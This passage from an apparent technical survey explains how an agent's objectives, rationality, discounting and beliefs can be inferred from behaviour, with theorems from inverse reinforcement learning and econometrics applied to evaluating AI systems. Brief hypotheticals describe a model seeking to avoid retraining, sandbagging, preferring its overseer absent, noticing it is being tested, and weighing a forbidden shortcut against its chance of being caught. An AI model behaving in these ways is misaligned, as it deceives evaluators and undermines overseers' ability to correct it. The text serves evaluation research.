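The algorithm first explores the environment without any reward function. Given a candidate reward function, it then estimates the highest achievable total reward and the total that the agent's recorded behaviour earns. The difference is the candidate's estimated score. If this estimate is accurate to within ε, raising the threshold by ε ensures that the algorithm accepts every function whose true score is within the original threshold, and none whose true score exceeds it by more than 2ε. In environments that a modest number of features can describe linearly, the amount of data required doesn't depend on the number of states.

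An evaluator could use such a score to test a specific suspicion, for example that a model aims to avoid retraining, without listing every objective that fits the observed behaviour. But computing the score requires estimating how well the best possible policy would do on that objective. This is feasible in a simulator, but for a language model that can write anything to anyone, nobody knows what the best policy would achieve.

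### Noisy choice and the scale of reward

A limit on the total shortfall doesn't say which mistakes the agent makes. *Boltzmann rationality*, the usual model of noisy choice, assumes that costly mistakes are rarer. For a single choice between A and B, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × g)),

where g is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and β measures rationality. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the better option.

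Suppose an agent picks A 73% of the time. The log-odds, ln(0.73/0.27), are about 1, so the agent's rationality β times its utility gap g is about 1. The agent might have β = 1 and g = 1, or β = 2 and g = 0.5. The possible pairs form the curve g = 1/β, which resembles the curve for ability and effort. Here too, more data would locate the curve more precisely but would not show where on it the agent lies.

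If we assume that β is between 0.5 and 4, the gap must be between 0.25 and 2. The upper limit on rationality gives the lower limit on the gap, and vice versa. Unlike a limit on the shortfall, this model excludes indifference, since an agent with no preference would choose A half the time.

Inferring the sign of the gap depends on assuming that β is positive. An agent with β = −1 and a gap of −1 prefers B but tends to choose against its preferences, so it also picks A 73% of the time. If β can be anywhere from −4 to 4, the gap can be any number that is at least 0.25 or at most −0.25, so we can't say which option the agent prefers.

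Varying a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, doesn't separate β from g either. When the answer is a single word, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds whatever the model's utilities are.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games. It assumes payoffs are a weighted sum of known features and describes rationality by its inverse, a temperature τ = 1/β. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the players' behaviour unchanged. Highly rational players in a low-stakes game therefore behave the same as less rational players in a high-stakes one.

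They solve this by *normalisation*, which means assuming a value for the length of the weight vector. They prove that behaviour then determines the weights and the temperature uniquely if and only if both the players' choice frequencies supply as many independent equations as there are weights and the players are not choosing uniformly at random. If there are too few equations, several combinations of weights and temperature still fit the behaviour. Virk and colleagues show how to build a region that contains all of these combinations with high probability, given an upper limit on the temperature.

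In simulations with a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations, the average error in the weights was 0.50 when the method assumed a temperature of 1 and 1.04 when it assumed 4. Normalisation gave an error of 0.12, close to the 0.14 obtained with the true temperature. However, the normalised method used the true length of the weight vector instead of the true temperature, so it still relied on a known quantity.

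If the assumed length is five times too large, the estimated temperature is also five times too high, but the ratios between the weights are still right. Normalisation can therefore show that a player values one feature three times as much as another. It can't show whether one player is more rational than another or merely cares more, unless a known payoff fixes the scale. It also can't recover the sign, because Virk and colleagues assume a positive temperature.

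### Which changes in reward stay invisible

Scale is one of several differences between reward functions that behaviour can conceal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes stay invisible under the common models, assuming unlimited data in one fixed environment. The most important is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states that end the task, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

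R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent can start a job and then finish or abandon it, with γ = 0.9. Under one reward function, it gets 0 for starting, 10 for finishing and 0 for abandoning. If Φ is 10 while the job is under way and 0 otherwise, the shaped reward function gives 9 for starting, 0 for finishing and −10 for abandoning. Under both functions, the discounted total is 9 for a finished job and 0 for an abandoned one. Once the job is under way, finishing is also better than abandoning by 10 under both. Even a noisy agent would therefore behave identically under both, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether finishing is rewarded or abandoning is penalised.

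The table lists the invisible changes for each model. The row for unknown β adds the scale ambiguity from the 73% example.

| Assumed behaviour | Reward changes that leave behaviour the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with every optimal action taken sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same |
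| Maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness, β known | The same as for Boltzmann-rational behaviour |
| Boltzmann-rational, β positive but unknown | The same again, plus multiplication by any positive number |

When an action can lead to several outcomes, we can change the rewards for those outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if two outcomes are equally likely, we can add 1 to the reward for one and subtract 1 from the reward for the other.

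Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining reward function leads to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, someone computing the best policy for the same environment can ignore potential shaping. Abel and Ho hold that reward numbers have meaning only through preferences, and on that view the two reward functions for the job might be the same objective.

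The ambiguity matters more for agents that discount the future inconsistently. Exponential discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t. People seem closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), under which preferences can reverse as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the later benefits. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A *naïve* agent buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a *sophisticated* one foresees this and doesn't buy it.

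For noisy versions of both agents, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. Unless the agent's discounting over the first step equals γ, almost every environment allows two reward functions that produce the same observed behaviour but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. So an observer with a perfect model of the agent's inconsistency still can't always tell what the agent would do if it were consistent.

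### When the rationality model is slightly wrong

All these results assume that the observer has the right model of the agent's mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. For each standard model, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how the observed policy can differ from the model without making the inference fail. They also cite Freedman et al. (2020), who found that an error about which options the agent had can be catastrophic.

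Some errors are mild. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer assumes a β twice the true value, the observer infers utility gaps half their true size but gets their signs and proportions right.

Other small errors matter only in some situations. Suppose an agent with β = 1 also picks at random on 1% of its choices, and the observer doesn't know this. If the true gap is 1, the inferred gap is 0.99. If the true gap is 10, the agent should almost never choose the worse option, but the random picks make it do so about once in 200 choices, and the inferred gap is 5.3. A true gap of 20 also gives 5.3. In each case, the observer's error about the choice probabilities is at most half a percentage point. This error distorts the inference more when the true gap is large because the inferred gap then depends entirely on how rare mistakes are.

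A wrong model of planning can even reverse the signs of the values an observer infers. Suppose an observer sees the naïve agent buy a gym membership and go home, assumes that the agent is optimal with exponential discounting, and takes going home to be worth 0. The observer must conclude that buying a membership is worth at least 0 in itself and that exercise isn't worth the effort. In fact, buying has a reward of −1, and with γ = 0.9, exercise followed by its benefits is worth 11 to an agent that already has a membership.

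*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations of how much a wrong assumption about an agent's rationality harms inference. The simulated agents were biased by changing parts of the equation that an optimal planner uses to value each state, which made them, for example, short-sighted, overoptimistic or too confident of controlling chance events. An observer computed a probability for each candidate reward function from the agents' behaviour. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities.

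In many of the tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon for an agent that actually discounted too steeply, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An approximate model can therefore be useful if it captures the agent's main bias.

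### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that some irrational agents reveal more about their objectives than optimal ones do, if the observer models them correctly. Suppose the utility gap between A and B could be 0.5, 1 or 2. An optimal agent picks A in every case, so its choices don't reveal the size of the gap. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks A 62%, 73% or 88% of the time, so an observer can identify the gap by watching for long enough. Chan and colleagues proved that there are problems with arbitrarily many candidate reward functions in which optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward and Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

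They then compared eight kinds of irrationality with optimal planning in 20 small random environments. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight gave better inference than optimal planning at some strength. The exception was a bias in how the agent perceives gains and losses. Many biases made inference worse at extreme strengths.

In a driving simulation, a driver that planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead had to merge into another lane. With a 7-step horizon, it merged in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions, so its behaviour provided only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about which one was correct. With a 3-step horizon, it went off the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed, and its behaviour provided 0.70 units. The shorter horizon made the driving worse but more informative, because the behaviour varied more with the reward function.

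Skalse and colleagues found a similar effect in comparisons between courses of action. Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones, because the frequency of errors shows how much the options differ in reward. They caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

The same caution applies to evaluators of AI systems, who usually don't know β and so can't tell a large gap from high rationality.

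## Theorems that use exclusion restrictions and changed environments

For the agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, rationality β times the utility gap g equals 1, which is one equation in two unknowns. Watching the agent in a second situation adds an equation but usually adds unknowns too, because its rationality and utility gap may both be different there. An exclusion restriction limits the number of unknowns. If the evaluator changes the gap by a known amount and rationality stays the same, there are two equations in two unknowns.

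Some changes of this kind don't help. Suppose the evaluator doubles everything at stake, so the gap becomes 2g. If β stays constant, the log-odds rise from 1 to 2 and the agent picks A 88% of the time. An agent with β = 1 and g = 1 would do this, but so would one with β = 2 and g = 0.5, because the new equation, 2βg = 2, is the old one multiplied by 2. Doubling the stakes can therefore test only whether β is constant. If the agent still picked A 73% of the time, β must have halved.

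Now suppose the evaluator leaves the original stakes alone and adds one unit of payoff to A, and the agent again picks A 88% of the time. The equations are

β × g = 1 and β × (g + 1) = 2.

Subtracting the first from the second gives β = 1, so g = 1. The pair β = 2 and g = 0.5 no longer fits, because an agent with those values would have picked A 95% of the time. With 1,000 choices in each condition, the standard error of β is about 0.12.

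This calculation assumes that the agent values the bonus at exactly one unit. If it values the bonus at v units, then β = 1/v and g = v, and the evaluator has learned only that the original gap is worth as much as one bonus. A language model that earns an extra "point" for choosing A may not care about points. Its choices would then stay the same, and β would remain unknown.

If we know only that v is positive, we can still determine the sign of β. The agent with β = −1 and g = −1 also picks A 73% of the time at first, but it would pick A only 50% of the time after a bonus that it values at one unit.

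The bonus must also leave rationality unchanged. An agent with a gap of 2 would produce the same two frequencies if its rationality rose from 0.5 to 0.67, perhaps because the bonus made it think harder. A third condition with a two-unit bonus can expose some errors of this kind. If the agent values that bonus at two units and its rationality is constant, it should pick A 95% of the time.

### Discount factors in dynamic choice

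Economists have studied exclusion restrictions most closely for choices that affect the future. In a *dynamic discrete choice model*, an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions. Each action brings an immediate payoff and changes the probabilities of the agent's next state. The agent also receives random payoff shocks that the researcher can't see, which make its choices look like those of a Boltzmann-rational agent. Researchers usually fix the scale of the shocks, which amounts to assuming β = 1.

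The discount factor γ is then the main unknown besides the payoffs. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that choices alone do not identify it. For any γ from 0 up to 1, some set of payoffs reproduces every choice probability exactly. Many researchers therefore assume a value such as 0.95.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study cases where an action has the same current payoff in two states but different future consequences. One example is a petrol station's reward programme. A tank of petrol is presumably worth the same to a driver with few reward points as to one with many, but the driver with many points is closer to a reward. If drivers buy more often as they approach the reward, they must give some weight to the future.

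Let L(x) be the log-odds of buying in state x, as opposed to not buying. If the current payoff from buying is the same in states x₁ and x₂, and the payoff from not buying is set to zero, then

L(x₁) − L(x₂) = γ × D × (m + γQm + γ²Q²m + …).

Here D describes how the effect of buying on the next state differs between x₁ and x₂, and Q holds the transition probabilities for an agent that never buys. The list m gives the negative logarithm of the probability of not buying in each state, which measures how much the option to buy is worth there. The researcher can estimate D, Q and m from the data, and the unknown payoffs have dropped out, so only γ is unknown.

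The equation may have more than one solution for γ, although many applied papers conclude that it determines γ. On the right side, γ is both the weight on the future and part of the sum that measures how much the future differs between the two states. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the left side is 0.04. A discount factor of 0.34 solves the equation because the sum is then about 0.12, and 0.34 × 0.12 is about 0.04. A discount factor of 0.95 also solves it. An agent this patient gives more weight to distant consequences, which in this example partly offset the near ones, so the sum is only about 0.04.

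Abbring and Daljord prove that there are finitely many solutions if values very close to 1 are excluded. The theorem requires that either the agent's choices differ between the two states or D × m is not zero. The solution is unique if the later terms cancel, as they do in Rust's study of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so what the manager did before the replacement no longer matters. An evaluator could give a test for an AI agent the same property by including an action that ends the episode or returns the environment to a fixed state.

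The equation may also have no solution, in which case the restriction or some other part of the model is inconsistent with the data. In the example with two solutions, the agent takes the action 49% of the time in the second state. At 48%, no discount factor would fit. However, a false restriction may still yield a solution, usually the wrong γ, and the data then don't reveal the error.

A second exclusion restriction can remove the spurious solutions, at least with unlimited data. In another example, the solutions are 0.17 and 0.90 under one restriction and 0.07 and 0.90 under the other, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Abbring and Daljord then add sampling noise so slight that the choice probabilities are unchanged to two decimal places. The solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 under one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 under the other, so no value satisfies both. The sensible estimate is then the union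 of two intervals, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

### Present bias and the shape of payoffs

An agent whose preferences reverse as time passes, like the one with the gym membership, has no single discount factor. A common model of such agents adds a present-bias factor b, which reduces the weight of all future rewards. With b = 0.4 and a daily discount factor γ = 0.99, two apples tomorrow are worth 0.79 of an apple today, but two apples in a year and a day are worth more than one in a year.

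*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) considers agents who foresee their own present bias. In a stationary model with J states, two exclusion restrictions leave at most J² pairs of the present-bias parameter b and the discount factor γ, except in degenerate cases. For ordinary discounting, one restriction leaves at most J values of γ, which sharpens the earlier theorem.

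In practice, b and γ may be hard to estimate separately. If the researcher sees only the last two periods of a task, only the product bγ affects the observed behaviour. Data from more periods can separate the two factors in principle, but they enter the equations almost interchangeably, so researchers can estimate the product precisely but each factor only poorly. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for direct evidence of reversals, such as an agent's willingness to restrict its own future options.

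Researchers who can't find two states with exactly equal payoffs may still be willing to assume something about the shape of the payoffs. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) prove that equalities between payoffs can reduce γ to one or a few values, while inequalities bound it. They apply this to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For fields where farmers plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability places γ between 0.681 and 0.848, below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume.

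Such assumptions need care with an AI system. For example, an evaluator might assume that a model always values a more complete solution at least as much as a less complete one. That would narrow the set, but it would also rule out sandbagging by assumption.

Hao and colleagues point out that the identified set for γ does not depend on the assumed scale of the shocks when the equalities only compare payoffs with each other. An evaluator can therefore learn about γ without knowing β, provided β is constant, but learns nothing about β. By contrast, the effect of a bonus of known size depends on its size relative to the noise, which is why it could identify rationality in the first example.

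### Is short foresight part of the objective?

Suppose an agent takes a reward of 5 now instead of 10 in three steps' time. If its objective discounts the future with γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth only 1.25 now, so the choice is optimal. If its objective has γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth about 8.6, so the agent loses about 3.6 by taking the 5. The same behaviour can therefore come from an impatient objective or from a planner that fails to look ahead.

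An evaluator has to choose between these interpretations before a bound on competence is meaningful. A rationality bound of 1 unit would allow the first and exclude the second. They also lead to different forecasts, since better planning would make the second agent wait for the larger reward, while the first would still take the smaller one.

Economists usually treat discounting as a preference and assume that the agent knows the probabilities of future states. Chan and colleagues instead treat short-sightedness as a form of irrationality. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, and so explain any far-sighted choice by an immediate reward.

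Treating all impatience as preference can give odd results. Abbring and colleagues report that an earlier study of margarine purchases by Daljord, Dubé and Kong estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this estimate means that shoppers care about next month only 3% as much as about this week. It seems more likely that they don't think ahead when buying margarine.

We can write the weight an agent gives to the next step as γ × f, where γ is how much it cares about that step and f is the share of the consequences it foresees. A weight of 0.41 then fits any γ from 0.41 to 1. The agent's beliefs also affect this weight. If it expects a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, it will multiply later rewards by 0.9 per step even if it is perfectly patient.

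One way to separate γ from f is to tell the model about the later consequences. If it takes the 5 when it has to work out the consequences itself, but waits for the 10 when the prompt states them, poor foresight probably explains the first choice. If it still takes the 5, it may be impatient, or it may not believe the prompt. This test needs its own exclusion restriction, which is that the description changes what the model foresees but not what it values.

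### Observing one objective in several environments

If a delivery robot plans perfectly, building a second road can show what it values. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an experimenter can learn about an agent's reward by freely choosing such changes to its environment. They assume that the agent is optimal in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state. Each observed policy then rules out the reward functions under which that policy would not be optimal, and the experimenter keeps those that no experiment has ruled out.

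A few experiments can be enough because each one can halve the range of rewards a state might have. Suppose the best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability 0.5 and to the worst otherwise. If it stays, the current state is worth at least 0.5. The experimenter then adjusts the probability and repeats the test, so ten experiments locate the reward to within about 0.001. Every state can have its own gamble in the same environment, so the experimenter can test them all at once.

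Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics can recover a non-constant reward function, up to its scale and an added constant, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. No experiment can rule out indifference, so they require success only when the agent is not indifferent. If only certain environments are available, choosing each experiment greedily extracts nearly as much information as possible.

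Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by a known λ. In a single environment, the reward functions that fit its policy have the form given earlier for an optimal agent, with −ζ(s, a) replaced by λ times the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes a in s. This term can be calculated from the policy, but V can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state remains undetermined.

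A second environment or discount factor can determine these numbers. For example, the two reward functions for the agent with a job to finish or abandon produced identical behaviour with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5, starting and then finishing is worth 5 under the function that rewards finishing and 9 under the one that rewards starting, so a noisy agent would start more often if it were rewarded for starting. An evaluator can't easily change a model's γ directly, but ending the run with a known probability after each step has the same effect if the model believes that probability and gets no reward after the run ends.

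Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward function identify it up to an added constant if the two settings are *value-distinguishing*. This means, roughly, that a change in the values for one setting can cancel against a change in the values for the other only if both changes are constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, the observer places the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ hold the transition probabilities in the two settings. The observer then stacks these pairs into one matrix. The policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, this requires the actions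 to lead to sufficiently different places.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the state changes on its own, regardless of what the agent does and of everything else, then no number of environments identifies the reward. For example, a trader whose trades can't move the market may like rising markets for their own sake, but this liking never affects the trades. Similarly, if a model prefers its overseer to be absent but has no influence over the overseer's schedule, its behaviour would not reveal the preference until it gained that influence.

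Meeting the rank condition also doesn't ensure that a badly wrong reward function will fit the observed behaviour noticeably worse than the true one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs two environments that meet the condition, but in which the observed agents are nearly optimal under the opposite of their true reward function. An observer who allows for small errors could therefore recover the opposite reward, and an agent trained on it would do badly in a new environment. The condition guarantees only that the equations have a unique solution. Cao and colleagues similarly note that small errors in the estimated policies matter little only if the system of equations is well conditioned.

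All these theorems take the agent's competence as given. Amin and Singh assume perfect planning, while Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume a known λ that is the same in every environment. If λ is constant but unknown, the scale of the reward is also unknown. If a model is less skilled in the second environment, the observer will wrongly attribute the resulting difference in behaviour to the model's objective.

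### Separate shifters for payoffs and for the cost of information

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) estimates preferences and a limit on competence together. In its model of *rational inattention*, a person decides how much to learn before choosing, because learning takes effort. A worker on an online platform sees a task and its wage but doesn't know how much she would dislike the work. She can find out more by studying the description, but each unit of information she gains lowers her utility by λ. This λ plays a similar part to the weight on randomness above, but it is a different quantity.

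Declining the task is worth 0 to her, and accepting it is worth α + δz + ω, where z is the wage and ω is the part she is unsure about. Given ω, her log-odds of accepting are

(log-odds of accepting on average over ω) + (α + δz + ω)/λ.

So 1/λ does the work of β, and cheaper information makes her choices follow her true payoffs more closely.

The identification argument uses two variables. The wage changes the payoff but not the cost of information, and the clarity of the description changes the cost but not the payoff. At each level of clarity, the share of workers who accept at each wage traces out a distribution of *switch points*, the wages at which they begin to accept. When information is expensive, workers know little about how the task would suit them, so they tend to switch at similar wages. When it is free, each worker switches at the wage that suits her, and the switch points spread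 out. With the variance of ω set to 1, Wang derives

δ² × S + 2 × δ × λ × C = 1,

where S is the variance of the switch points and C is their covariance with the log-odds of accepting at that wage. If information is almost free at some level of clarity, the second term vanishes there and the largest S gives δ. The equation then gives λ at every other level.

Wang applied the model to data from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The estimated cost of information was close to zero when descriptions stated both what the work was and how much there was. At the original wages, workers took 2.62% of tasks on average under the estimated information costs, and the model predicts that they would take 12.87% with full information. An observer who ignored the cost of information might have concluded that workers disliked the tasks much more than they did.

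For an AI model, the payoff variable could be the number of points a task earns or how far its outcome serves a goal the evaluator suspects the model has. The cost variable could be how clear the documentation is or how much reasoning the model may do before answering. The uncertain part, ω, would be whatever the model has to work out about how the task affects its objective. An evaluator can assign both variables at random, which economists can seldom do, and so can keep them independent of how hard or attractive the tasks are.

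Random assignment doesn't guarantee that each variable affects what it should and nothing else. The model may not value points at all. An unusually generous offer may suggest that the task is a test, which could change how the model values every option. Clearer documentation and extra reasoning are supposed to change only how hard it is for the model to get information, but they may also change the payoffs. Clearer documentation may hint at the answer the evaluator hopes for. Extra reasoning gives the model more opportunity to notice that it is being evaluated, and the model may disfavour it if training penalised long answers.

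The assumption that information is almost free in some condition is probably the hardest to defend, because no prompt or reasoning budget makes a very hard problem easy. Without it, Wang's equation still gives bounds. The second term can't be negative when δ is positive, so δ is at most 1/√S in every condition. If the largest variance is 4, for example, δ is at most 0.5. A smaller δ implies a larger λ, so the values of λ calculated from δ = 0.5 are lower limits. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that information was almost free in the easiest condition would overestimate the weight the model gives to points and underestimate how much its ignorance limits it.

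## Theorems on predicting an agent in a setting not yet observed

Most of the theorems so far assume that the agent knows how its environment works. If it may be mistaken, its beliefs are a third unknown alongside its objective and competence. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who sees only the landing can't tell whether the drone is trying to cause a crash, has a false belief about the address, or steers badly.

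Economists often infer beliefs from bets, and they face the same problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) gives the example of inferring what probability a woman assigns to her sick husband's recovery. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays $20 if he recovers and one that pays $80 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her probability of his recovery must be 0.8, because 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80. But if a dollar is worth four times as much to her when he is well, her probability must be 0.5, because 0.5 × 4 × 20 = 0.5 × 80.

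*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result for two possible states of the world. If utility may depend on the state, then for any belief that gives both states some probability, there is a utility function that reproduces all the agent's choices. This is because the choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state.

This matters for prediction because beliefs can change while goals stay the same. Suppose a model declines a forbidden shortcut that would gain it 2 units. It may believe it has a 50% chance of getting caught and losing 10 units, or a 5% chance of getting caught and losing 100. The expected loss is 5 in both cases. If the model then learns that the true chance is 10%, the expected loss becomes 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it would take the shortcut only in the first case.

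Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of a language model, so its actions are our only evidence. In a pure conversation, those actions are all text, so an observer can't check the model's statements against other behaviour. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools or write software may provide better evidence.

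They also found that a prompt can affect a model's beliefs in ways its writer didn't intend. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, partly because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With role prompts from an honesty benchmark, by contrast, a single message telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself correctly. An evaluator who uses a prompt to change only a model's beliefs is therefore relying on an exclusion restriction that may be false.

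Some ambiguity about an agent's beliefs doesn't affect predictions of what it will do. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about which room it is in, but we don't need to settle that to predict that they won't get into the office. Researchers can also recover beliefs and desires together if they have examples in which both are known. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this in a simulator that records the agents' true mental states, and explicitly does not claim that the method would identify those states without the records.

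### What a competent agent would do

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume the agent's objective is known and ask how far its behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another. They represent its beliefs as a *structural causal model*, a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and hidden random causes. The dependencies between variables contain no loops. An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the remaining rules then determine the consequences. They assume the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its model. The model only has to describe the agent's behaviour, so the agent need not contain anything that resembles a causal model.

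An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for every variable after every decision it could take there. The model can still be wrong about what causes those outcomes, so two agents grounded in the same training environment can predict different outcomes in a new setting.

The *preference gap* between decisions d and d′ is the expected utility of d minus that of d′ under the agent's model of the new setting. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1. The observer can't see this model and has to consider every model that fits the training data. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it isn't the best under any of these models, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

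Suppose the new setting fixes some variables Z at the value z, and the agent sees the context c. Let Y be its utility, and let P(· ; d) and E(· ; d) be probabilities and averages in training when it takes decision d. The first theorem is that a grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) > H(d′) for some pair of decisions, where

L(d) = E(Y | c, z; d) × P(c, z; d) / [P(c, z; d) + 1 − P(z; d)]

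H(d′) = [E(Y | c, z; d′) × P(c, z; d′) + 1 − P(z; d′)] / [P(c, z; d′) + 1 − P(z; d′)].

L(d) is the lowest expected utility of d in the new setting under any grounded model, and H(d′) is the highest expected utility of d′ under any such model. If L(d) > H(d′), no grounded agent would choose d′. If no pair of decisions satisfies this inequality, there are always models that fit the data perfectly but have different best decisions.

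### Two models of the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. The treatments are labelled A and B, and the two levels of blood pressure are labelled 0 and 1. The table gives the share of patients with each combination of blood pressure and outcome in training.

| Treatment | Level 1, recovers | Level 1, doesn't recover | Level 0, recovers | Level 0, doesn't recover |
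|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so a grounded AI whose goal is patient recovery will prefer B. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. In training, B worked for every patient at that level and A for only half, so we might expect the AI to keep choosing B.

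However, patients who are naturally at level 1 may differ from the others in unrecorded ways, such as fitness, so the data don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug moved them to level 1. The AI's model includes some belief about this, and Bellot and colleagues give two possible models that both reproduce the table exactly. In the first, fixing everyone's blood pressure at level 1 gives B a success rate of 80% and A 20%. In the second, it gives B 40% and A 80%, so the AI would switch to A.

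Here the AI sees no further context, so both denominators in the theorem equal 1 and the bounds work like those for missing test answers. B's success rate is between 0.4 (if none of the other 60% would recover) and 1 (if all of them would). A's is between 0.2 and 0.8. The preference gap is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for B over A, and at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for A over B. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

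The data narrow the range of B's advantage from [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.8]. Most of that range favours B, but this doesn't make B the likely choice, because the observer has no probabilities for the models that fit the data.

Whether the observer can predict the AI depends partly on q, the share of training patients at level 1. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, as in the example, the observer can rule out the worse treatment only if the two success rates at level 1 differ by more than (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.4, the difference would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. With q = 0.8, it would have to exceed 0.25, so the actual difference of 0.5 would be enough.

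The AI's own choices contribute little to this prediction. The AI must sometimes try each treatment, or the table would have gaps, but a clinical trial without any AI could have supplied the same table. The prediction comes from the assumption that the AI has learned the table and values recovery. Its choices can still refute that assumption, because no grounded model with this utility would fit if the AI usually chose A in training.

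### If the utility or the competence is uncertain

The theorem assumes that the observer sees the agent's true utility in the training data, that the agent is grounded there, that it maximises expected utility, and that the observer knows what will change in the new setting. Bellot and colleagues relax each of these assumptions. The next table gives the resulting minimum gaps in the medical example.

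| What the observer assumes | Gap for B over A is at least | Gap for A over B is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, grounded AI, blood pressure fixed at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI values a proxy that matches at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Known utility, grounded AI, 90% of new patients at level 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
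| Known utility, grounded AI, unknown change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |
| Grounded AI, unknown utility | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probability for any event may differ from the true one by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these minimums by sampling random distributions and keeping the lowest result, which can miss the extreme cases. Moving 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives the exact minimums, −0.6 and −0.9.

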